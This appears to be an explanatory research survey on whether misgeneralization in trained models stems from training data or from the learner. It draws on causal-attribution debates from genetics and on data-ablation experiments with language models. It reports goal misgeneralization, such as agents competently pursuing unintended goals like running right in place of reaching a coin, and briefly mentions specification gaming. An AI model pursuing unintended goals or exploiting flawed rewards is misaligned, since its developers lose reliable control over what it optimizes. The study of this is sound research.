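# Telling apart data-driven and learner-driven causes of misgeneralization

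## What misgeneralization is and where its cause can lie

Misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning model behaves competently on new inputs but follows a different rule from the one its designers intended, although both rules fitted the training data well. The standard example is a video-game agent described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which lay at the right-hand end of every training level. When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

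This agent learned "run right" instead of "reach the coin", possibly because running right was always rewarded in the training levels. The cause could also be the learner, meaning everything in training other than the dataset, such as the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it. A developer will build new levels or change the learner depending on which one they blame, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to a change that doesn't fix the problem.

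### Lost skill and wrong goal

An agent that falls into the first pit of an unfamiliar level has lost a skill. The coin agent kept its skills but used them for a goal nobody intended, which is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in one agent. In training, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and kept losing reward. The reward function was correct throughout, so this was not specification gaming. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explains that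 in specification gaming, a system exploits a poor choice of reward.

Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization differ somewhat. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through its environment. The first is that the agent pursues some reward function R. Under this explanation, the path's probability is an average over candidate reward functions, p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), where η_agt(R) is the prior weight on each R. The second is that the agent is a "device", a fixed mapping from situations to actions with no goal behind it, and the path's probability is averaged over devices in the same way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns low reward in the new environment and its paths are more probable under the goal-directed explanation than under the device explanation. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

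Shah and colleagues use a looser test that works for any learning system. The model's behaviour must fit some unintended goal, and the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform that task well. Without the second condition, an agent that could no longer recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place might be misdiagnosed as having the wrong goal. In both definitions, a goal is a pattern in behaviour and need not involve an inner desire.

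Misgeneralization can also occur without a game or a reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to request. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" The dialogues fit the rules "request whatever is unknown" and "request something before answering" equally well.

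### Cues, distributions and underspecification

The training distribution is the mix of inputs a model receives in training, including how often each kind appears. A shifted distribution is a different mix that the model receives in testing or in use. An intended cue is the feature the model should rely on (the coin). A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the answer in training but not in use (the right-hand end).

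*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious cue by dividing the input into a core part and a second part. The second part is spurious if it adds information about the answer, beyond what the core part gives, during training but not during deployment. This definition fits a well-known medical failure, in which a skin lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show. If so, the ink added information during training, and the most accurate model on that data had to use it.

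The coin example falls outside this strict definition. In training, the coin's position already determines where to go, and the right-hand end adds no information. The two cues are duplicates, so a model could ignore either one without performing worse there. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction. It calls the ink case a structural failure and the coin case underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

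Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so many pairs (β, D) fit them equally well, and some of these pairs predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

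Neural networks trained on the same data can also generalize differently when only the seed changes, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on one dataset about whether one sentence implies another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The effect may be weaker in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language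 Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models with different seeds diverge during training, and that the larger ones then slowly converge again while the smaller ones never do.

A distinguishing example, meaning a training example on which the intended rule and the wrong rule give different answers, would remove the ambiguity. For the coin agent, that is a level where the coin is not at the right-hand end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this for agents with a true goal and an unintended proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than an amount C below the best achievable.

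A few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to prevent misgeneralization. Suppose that a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, that total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and that training stops at any policy within ε of the best average. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at this policy, which then falls more than βC short in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar lemma, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. Whether misgeneralization occurs also depends on the learner, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they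 do not model inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data about equally well.

### What goes into a training run

Most current models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights.

An experiment with brackets shows the parts of a run clearly because its data were designed to leave two candidate rules open. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. A network could answer "true" whenever a string had as many opening as closing brackets, or only when the brackets nested properly.

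1. The dataset supplied a million strings with their labels. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so it contained no distinguishing example.
2. The architecture, here a transformer (the design behind most language models) with one to three layers, fixed which functions the weights could express and which of them were easy to reach. The input encoding fixed what the network received: one token per bracket, plus markers for the start and end.
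3. One seed fixed the starting weights, and another fixed the order of the strings.
4. The network labelled some strings, and the loss function turned its errors into a single number, L.
5. The optimizer moved every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which was 0.0001 here. In some runs the optimizer also applied weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero.
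6. Steps 4 and 5 repeated until the network labelled at least 99% of held-out strings correctly.

Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Two-layer and three-layer networks learned either nesting or counting, depending on the seed and the other settings. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting, but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting. Every network was trained on the same million strings, so these differences come from the learner. Because the effect of weight decay varied with depth, it is hard to call it, or any other single ingredient, a bias towards a particular rule.

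In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its own actions, the dataset is harder to separate from the learner. Shah and colleagues treat the dataset as the inputs over which the algorithm computes its losses, often records of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The agent's actions help produce these records, so a different learner will gather different experience even if the experimenter holds the levels and the reward function fixed.

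Language models add another complication because they are trained in several successive runs. Pretraining on billions or trillions of examples produces a general base model, and fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is far smaller than d or k. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with r = 2, LoRA trains 4,000 numbers instead of a million.

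Choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning changes the learner, and this can affect generalization even when both methods reach a similar loss. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches the loss of full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of post-training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that the two methods still change the weights differently. LoRA often introduces strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained weights, and models with fewer of these directions generalize better outside the training distribution.

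In a fine-tuning run, the starting weights are part of the learner, but earlier data shaped them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one object in a maze and then a different one. The agents' preferences for features of the first object persisted after the second stage, even when the second object lacked those features. A learner-driven cause at one stage may therefore originate in the data from the previous stage.

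### Two explanations of one behaviour

These terms make the two explanations of the coin agent testable. A data-driven cause is a property of the training data that, if changed while the learner is held fixed, changes the wrong generalization. On this account, the agent runs right because running right was never a mistake in the training levels, and the same learner would have gone for the coin if some levels had placed it elsewhere. A learner-driven cause is a property of the learner that, if changed while the data is held fixed, changes the wrong generalization. On this account, "run right" and "go for the coin" both earned full reward, but this network and optimizer learned "run right" more easily, and another learner would have learned to go for the coin from the same levels.

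Langosco and colleagues put more weight on the learner. They argue that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy correlated with the intended goal, but that such a proxy is not sufficient. Since these proxies are common in complex environments, they conclude that the outcome depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. A learner may favor a proxy because the proxy uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal. The argument is reasonable as a guide to what developers should expect in general, but it does not settle any single case, where breaking the correlation might be easy and might be enough.

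Watching the trained agent does not show which explanation is correct either, since it would run right under both. Each explanation is a claim about what would have happened with different levels or a different learner, and a single run tests only one dataset with one learner. Repeating the run with new seeds can show that the data left the rule open, but only if the runs learn different rules. If they all learn the same rule, the data may have forced it, or a strong inductive bias may have led every run to it. The coin agents behaved consistently across seeds even though their levels did not force them to learn a particular rule. Both explanations can also be true at once, since the effect of new levels may depend on which learner trains on them.

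To tell whether the data or the learner caused a misgeneralization, researchers intervene on the training run or estimate what an intervention would do. They can keep the learner the same and change the data, either by removing chosen examples (data ablation) or by adding distinguishing ones, then retrain and measure the difference. When retraining for every question is impractical, they estimate the effect of examples. An influence function approximates how a model's behaviour would shift if one training example counted slightly more or less. A datamodel is a simple function, fitted to many retrained models, that predicts a model's output from the examples in its training set.

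Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change the learner. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) uses composite images in which two tiles both predict the label. It finds that changing the network's activation function, the small formula inside each node, can change which tile the network relies on. Finally, researchers can vary both in a crossed design, training every learner on every dataset. This shows whether a change of data has the same effect on each learner.

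## When blame can be divided between data and learner

The two kinds of cause are easier to compare when the outcome of a training run is measured as a number. Let b(D, L, s) be the rate at which a model follows the wrong cue after learner L trains on dataset D with seed s, measured on test inputs where the two cues point to different answers, such as levels with the coin away from the right-hand end. Because the seed alone can change what a model learns, researchers average b over many seeds to get B(D, L).

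The data effect of replacing D1 with D2, under a fixed learner L, is B(D1, L) − B(D2, L). The learner effect of replacing L1 with L2, on a fixed dataset D, is B(D, L1) − B(D, L2). Either effect is positive when the change reduces the wrong behaviour. The spread across seeds also matters, because an average rate of 50% may mean that every model follows the wrong cue half the time or that half the models always follow it.

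Both definitions fit a general formula from the philosophy of causation. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W), where E is the level of the effect, C1 is the cause as it actually was, C0 is some alternative to it, and W is the background conditions, which are the same in both terms. For a data effect, C0 is the other dataset and W is the learner.

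### An invented example

Suppose that two datasets and two learners give the following wrong-cue rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Learner L1 | Learner L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset D1 | 90% | 20% |
| Dataset D2 | 10% | 10% |

Moving from D1 and L1 to D2 and L2 lowers the rate by 80 points, from 90% to 10%. How much of that drop is due to the data and how much to the learner depends on which the developer changes first. If the data change first, they account for all 80 points and the new learner for none. If the learner changes first, the rate falls to 20%, so the learner accounts for 70 points and the data for only 10.

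One way to settle this is to average over the two orders, which gives (80 + 10)/2 = 45 points for the data and (0 + 70)/2 = 35 for the learner. The two shares add up to 80 and neither factor gets special treatment. But 45 points is not the result of any change that the developer could make. New data bring 80 points with L1 and 10 with L2. The gap between those two figures, 70 points, is the interaction:

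[B(D1, L1) − B(D2, L1)] − [B(D1, L2) − B(D2, L2)] = 80 − 10 = 70.

Epidemiologists use the same averaging to divide responsibility for a disease among its risk factors. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define a factor's sequential share as the further drop in disease from removing it after certain other factors, divided by the original amount of disease. The order of removal changes each factor's share but not the total. K factors can be removed in K! orders, so for ten risk factors for stroke they averaged over a random sample of orders.

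The method also covers cases where one factor affects another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. Reinforcement learning has the same complication, since the agent helps produce its own training data. D must then mean the levels and the reward function, and a learner effect includes whatever the new learner gains by gathering different experience.

Measuring each effect from the original setup avoids the question of order, but the effects can then add up to more than the total possible loss. In the example, this gives 80 points for the data and 70 for the learner, or 150 in total, when there were only 90 to lose. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes a case with two workplace exposures that no worker has together. Calculated separately, they account for 16.7% and 37.5% of cancers, which sums to 54%, but calculated jointly they account for about 44%.

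Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, distinguishes effects measured as differences from effects measured as ratios. Suppose the rates for L1 and L2 were 80% and 40% on D1, and 20% and 10% on D2. L2 halves the rate on both datasets, so there is no interaction in ratios. But it lowers the rate by 40 percentage points on D1 and only 10 on D2, so there is an interaction of 30 points in differences. The original example still has an interaction in ratios, because L2 divides the rate by 4.5 on D1 and leaves it unchanged on D2.

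### Why no split is unique

The classic objection to dividing blame between causes comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) separates two questions. The first is which of two alternative causes produced an outcome, such as whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many ordinary genes combined with the environment. The second is how much each cause contributed when all of them acted together. When two men each build part of a wall, we can compare their work by counting each man's bricks. When one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick makes no sense as a measure of who did more.

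The usual way around this is the analysis of variance, which divides up the variation in a population instead of a single outcome. In Lewontin's notation,

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e,

where Y is an individual's score, μ the population mean, G the average score of everyone with the same genes, E the average score of everyone in the same environment, GE the interaction and e the remaining error. Lewontin's objection is that G and E are averages over whichever environments and genes the population happens to contain. The result is a "local analysis", and a different population can give a different one even if genes and environments work in exactly the same way.

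In the invented example, the shares of variance depend on how many models are trained in each of the four cells. If researchers train equally many in each, the choice of dataset accounts for about 45% of the variance between cells, the choice of learner for 27% and the interaction for 27%. If nine models in ten use L2 instead, with each learner's models still split evenly between the datasets, the dataset's share falls to 25% and the learner's rises to 38%. This reverses their ranking, although all four wrong-cue rates are unchanged. The statistics don't determine which distribution should count as the standard one. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, asks whether it should be a uniform distribution, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced.

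Lewontin's alternative is the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. For a trained model, this is the table of B(D, L). He allows one exception, when the gap between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The effects then add up, and neither the order nor the population matters. He warns against assuming this because a measured interaction is small, since it may be small only within the narrow range studied. For example, a laboratory that had tried only datasets like D2 would conclude that the learner makes no difference.

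Even a full table can leave the cause of a data effect unclear. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects from measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The same difficulty arises with datasets. If D1 and D2 differ in coin position, size and scenery, a data effect of 80 points does not show which of these properties was responsible. To find out, researchers need pairs of datasets that differ in only one property.

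Northcott agrees with Lewontin about the analysis of variance but argues that we can divide responsibility for a single outcome, as long as we state the comparison. He imagines a farmer who can upgrade either the fertilizer or the breed of plant. For one pair of possible upgrades, fertilizer adds 7.5 units of height and breed adds 2.5. For another pair, fertilizer adds 3 and breed adds 5. Neither is the stronger cause in any absolute sense, but the farmer can still choose between the upgrades in a given pair.

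This seems the right way to read the coin agent too. Suppose the invented example also includes a dataset D3 that differs only slightly from D1 and leaves L1 at 85%. Compared with D3, the data effect is 5 points, and the learner effect of switching to L2 is still 70. Compared with D2, the data effect is 80 points. Whether the data was the cause therefore depends on which other dataset it is compared with.

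### The argument that inductive bias decides

Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for goal misgeneralization, the correlated proxy and a training environment diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. They call these necessary but "by no means sufficient", and they regard both as too common in real problems to decide the outcome. They therefore conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias.

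The premises are plausible, and the conclusion is fair if it is about what differs between cases. If nearly every environment offers a proxy, the presence of one can't explain why some agents go wrong and others don't. But that is a claim about variation in a population, so Lewontin's objection applies. He points out that even when genes account for all of a trait's variation (a heritability of 1.0), a simple change of environment could still alter the trait completely. Similarly, if every training level has its coin at the right-hand end, coin position accounts for none of the variation between agents, but moving some coins may still correct the behavior of them all. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, with the same learner, the agents went for the coin far more often, which is a large data effect by the definition above.

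The argument also works in reverse. A bias towards "run right" is not sufficient for the failure, since enough levels that punish running right should override it. Inductive bias is also at least as common as proxies. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) reviews the argument that a learning procedure must favour some conclusions over others to infer anything beyond its training data. If we discount a factor because it is always present, we should discount the learner's bias and conclude that the outcome depends mostly on the data.

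The premises establish that the failure needs both a proxy in the data and a learner biased towards it. Oftedal, writing about behavioural genetics, calls this interaction in a loose sense, meaning that both factors contribute, and reserves the strict sense for effects that are not additive. The loose sense applies to every trained model, and it gives no reason to treat the learner as the more important cause or the two as equal. Northcott explains that people are tempted to call the factors equal because they compare each one with its complete absence. A plant with no genes would have zero height, and so would a plant with no environment, so each factor seems to account for all of the height. Similarly, an agent would avoid the failure if its training data contained no proxy or if its learner had no bias towards the proxy. But developers rarely have such a choice. They choose between two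 real datasets or two real learners, and the effect of changing the dataset need not equal the effect of changing the learner.

Langosco and colleagues' conclusion is still correct in some cases. If nobody can collect distinguishing examples, the proxy fits every available dataset, and only changing the learner can help. The skin lesion classifier is closer to the opposite extreme. If the surgical ink did add information, another learner could avoid using it only by fitting the training data worse.

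### How data and bias substitute for each other

Training data rule out candidate rules, and inductive bias chooses among those that remain. The more the data rule out, the less is left for the bias to decide. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, turn this into a quantity that they call inductive bias complexity:

Ĩ = −log P( e(θ, p) ≤ ε | e(θ, q) ≤ ε₀ ).

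Here θ is a rule drawn at random from a very broad set, e is its error, q is the training distribution, p is the test distribution, ε is the error allowed in testing, and ε₀ is the error allowed in training. Some fraction of the rules that fit the training data also generalize, and the formula converts that fraction into an amount of information. The smaller the fraction, the more information the learner must supply.

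Data that eliminates wrong rules reduces the information the learner must supply. Suppose 1,024 rules fit the training data and 4 of them, or 1/256, generalize. The learner must then supply 8 bits to narrow the choice to those 4. If new examples eliminate 960 of the wrong rules, 64 remain, the fraction rises to 1/16, and the learner needs to supply only 4 bits. But if the new examples are more levels with the coin at the right-hand end, "run right" and "go for the coin" both still fit the data, however many levels are added.

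Boopathy and colleagues find that the inductive bias needed to generalize falls roughly linearly with the number of training examples, because each example provides about the same amount of information. Their approximation assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the test distribution. This limits how far the result applies to misgeneralization, where the training examples come from a different distribution and what matters is how many wrong rules they exclude.

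The amount of bias a task requires also depends on the set of rules one starts from. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) estimates it for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The earlier method had given an upper bound of 3.43 × 10³² bits. The new one gave 2,670 bits when the candidate rules came from a kernel method, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, and 327 bits when they were neural networks. Some of the drop from the first figure reflects a better estimate, but the last two figures come from the same method and differ about eightfold. The choice of comparison matters here as much as it did for Northcott's farmer, because much of the bias the task requires is already present in the choice of a neural network.

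*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) notes that a learner needs less data when it already has more of the bias that the task requires. Some experimental evidence comes from *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026), which tested language models on writing kernels, small programs for fast computation. Adding an inductive bias to the method raised the rate of correct programs from 2% to 12% for a general Qwen model, but only from 22% to 23% for the version with further pretraining on code. The extra data had apparently provided most of the benefit that the added bias could, although this is only one pair of models and most of the programs were still incorrect.

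Substitution also explains the pattern in the invented table. Both learners score 10% on D2 because it rules out the wrong cue. D1 fits both rules, and the learners' scores on it differ by 70 points. Fixing the failure by changing the data therefore does not show that the learner played no part in it.

### Factors on the border

These definitions need a boundary between D and L, and some ingredients could go on either side. A workable convention is that D contains the examples on which the run under study computes its loss, and L contains everything else. Another boundary would also work, as long as the experimenter states it and keeps to it.

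Someone fine-tuning a model treats its pretrained weights as part of the learner, but the company that pretrained it treats them as a product of data. If two base models differ only in their pretraining text, both will measure the same difference between them, but the fine-tuner will call it a learner effect and the company will call it a data effect. Writing the rate as b(D_pre, D_fine, L, s), with separate arguments for the pretraining and fine-tuning data, avoids this confusion.

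Even an architecture can carry information from a dataset. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed activation functions of small transformers with adjustable curves and tuned the curves on one dataset. They then froze the curves and trained new models with them, on the same dataset or another. Only the curves, described by 128 numbers, carried over to the new models, but they improved results on all seven datasets when the tuning and training datasets were the same. Curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than standard activation functions on ordinary language and code. Curves tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the numbers recorded something about structure and not just word frequencies. By the convention above, the curves belong to the learner when the new models are trained, even though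 the first dataset shaped them.

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored photographs. The copies count as data because they enter the loss, whether the developer stores them in advance or the program makes them during training. In the second case, the random choice of alterations counts as part of the seed. Augmentation can also serve the same purpose as an architectural choice. A developer who wants a model to ignore an object's position in a picture can add shifted copies or use a convolutional network, whose design makes it largely insensitive to position.

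If the training data is ordered randomly, the order counts as part of the seed. Boopathy and colleagues treat it this way in their later paper, where they sample networks by varying the starting weights and data order together. A deliberate order, such as easy examples before hard ones, counts as part of the learner because it leaves the collection of examples unchanged. If the order divides training into separate runs, each run has its own D, and earlier runs affect later ones through their starting weights.

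Input encoding is harder to assign to either data or learner. It is treated here as part of the learner, because the same sentence can reach a network as whole words, fragments or single letters. Teney and colleagues count tokenization, which splits text into such units, among the things that can distinguish one data domain from another. They have some reason to, since curves tuned on text split into single characters did not transfer at all to their other language datasets. An encoding can also remove a cue. If software crops the surgical ink out of each photograph before the network receives it, one researcher may call this a new encoding and another a cleaned dataset, but the intervention and its effect are the same.

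The loss function is part of the learner, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* lists losses alongside architectures and optimizers as sources of inductive bias. But weights on individual examples are better treated as a change to the data, because a loss that counts one example twice equals, up to a constant factor, an ordinary loss on a dataset that contains the example twice.

Within the learner, whether a cause belongs to the loss or to the rest of the training procedure depends partly on how the training is described. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies features such as early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. It treats the final weights as if they exactly minimized the training loss L plus a hidden penalty R. At such a minimum, ∇R = −∇L, so the penalty can be estimated from the slope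 of the loss, which is measurable. For early stopping in gradient descent, this method recovers the penalty that theory predicts, which is proportional to the squared size of the weights. A developer could remove early stopping, add that penalty to the loss and train again. If the estimate is good, the new run ends at the same weights, and a cause that one researcher had attributed to the optimizer is now part of the loss.

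## Removing or adding training data and retraining

The most direct way to measure a data effect, B(D1, L) − B(D2, L), is to remove or add examples with a suspected property and retrain the same learner. The comparison isolates the effect of that property only to the extent that the two datasets match in every other respect.

### The procedure

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Among other properties, they studied the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, while "I'm playing anymore" is not.

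1. They named the property, X, and wrote a filter that recognises sentences with it.
2. They used the filter to split the corpus into the sentences with X and the rest.
3. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the rest alone, from the same starting weights.
4. They gave both models pairs of sentences that differ only in X, and counted how often each model assigned the correct sentence the higher probability.

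The model trained on the whole corpus chose correctly in 86% of pairs. The model trained without X chose correctly in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the first model apparently learned the rule from the sentences the filter removed.

To study misgeneralization, researchers need test inputs in step 4 that separate the intended rule from the wrong one.

### What else has to stay the same

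Removing examples makes the dataset smaller, which can lower accuracy by itself, so researchers usually compare against removing an equal number of random examples. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 15 grammatical constructions. For each one, they used influence scores to pick 60,000 Wikipedia sentences that did not contain the construction but seemed to help a model learn it. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy on the construction by a median of 12 points more than retraining without 60,000 random ones. They also tested each retrained model on the other constructions. Removing the sentences picked for a construction lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those picked for another construction lowered it by only 0.3, so the sentences helped mainly with the construction they were picked for.

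The removed examples and the random ones should also match in length and format. Otherwise, researchers may be measuring the effect of long sentences or rare words. Dai and colleagues paired each chosen sentence with a random one of the same length and similar word frequency. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) removed sentences that directly demonstrate how English forms yes/no questions, and some models then became slightly better at such questions. They attribute this to the removed sentences being unusually complex, which left a simpler corpus that was easier to learn from. When researchers add documents instead, a good control is a set of documents with the same format and topic but the opposite content.

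Removing examples also reduces the number of weight updates if every run makes the same number of passes through its data, and an undertrained model can look like one that lacks the property. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the removed examples with others or by comparing the models after the same number of updates.

Even then, results from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) can be misleading. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contained solved arithmetic problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the sequence. The model could do the arithmetic or continue the sequence. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while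 its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. An ablation that compared only two such checkpoints could show an effect of about 80 percentage points even if removing the data made no difference.

A difference between seeds can also look like a data effect, as the 100 copies of BERT showed. Dai and colleagues therefore trained five original models and gave each retrained model the same starting weights and data order as its original. Removing the chosen sentences did more harm than removing the random ones in all five cases. If the two removals were equally harmful, this would happen with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed. Their drop from 86% to 54% is probably too large to be noise, but a change of a few points could be noise. For example, in their model trained on just 68 million tokens, removing sentences with reflexives such as "himself" raised accuracy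 on reflexives by 3.6 points.

### How sentence types select a grammar rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers with 50 random seeds on each dataset to study which grammar rule they learn. In one task, the model turned statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary instead and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In every training question, the first auxiliary belonged to the main clause, so both rules fitted the data.

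The models' second task was to repeat a statement unchanged. The researchers varied only these statements, not the questions. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause interrupting the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Others were right-branching, with the extra clause at the end. Models from all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the training data had no centre-embedded statements, but the models strongly favoured it when all the statements were centre-embedded. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

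This is a clear data effect, but an unusual one. Repeating a statement doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so the added statements changed which question rule the models learned without ruling out either. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model reading centre-embedded sentences has to track which verb belongs to which subject across an interruption, and that a tree-like representation does this more efficiently than counting nearby words. The model can then use that representation for questions too. Data can therefore affect which rule a network learns by changing what else it has learned, as well as by ruling out alternatives.

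In the second experiment, models changed verbs from past to present tense. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule correctly gives "smiles", which agrees with "zebra", while agreement with the nearest noun gives "smile". When 5% of training sentences were centre-embedded, models from most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences where the two rules give different answers. As the share rose to 50%, models from most seeds came to follow the hierarchical rule on both sentence types.

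Mixed data also made training unstable. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on distinguishing questions every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|,

where Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. Runs with a low value had always settled on one rule and ended at either 100% or 0%. Runs with a high value swung between the two rules, even though their training loss and ordinary test accuracy looked steady. When nearly all the statements were of one type, most runs settled on the matching rule. When 10% were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, some seeds settled on the hierarchical rule, some on the linear rule and others on neither.

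The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five distinct structures among the centre-embedded statements, models handled the structures they had seen but could not extend the rule to new ones. Between about 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues explain the instability as competition between rules that different parts of the data support. When the competing rules are closely balanced, the starting weights and data order could then determine which one a model learns.

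These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, but the swings in OLMo3-32B suggest that something similar happens in much larger models. Wen and colleagues continued training one of its checkpoints on selected parts of the original data. Text from periods when the model had improved at the arithmetic kept it doing arithmetic, text from periods when it had copied sequences kept it copying, and random text left it swinging between the two. This was a small test on a single task, but it indicates that the data in each stretch of training help determine which behaviour dominates.

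### Rules learned without direct examples

In other ablations, a model learns the rule even after researchers remove every example of it they can find. Linguists call this method filtered-corpus training. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which an article and an adjective come before a number. Transformers still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed a range of constructions, one at a time, from a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words and found mostly modest effects. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the same method and reports that transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, but that the two generalised equally well to the missing constructions.

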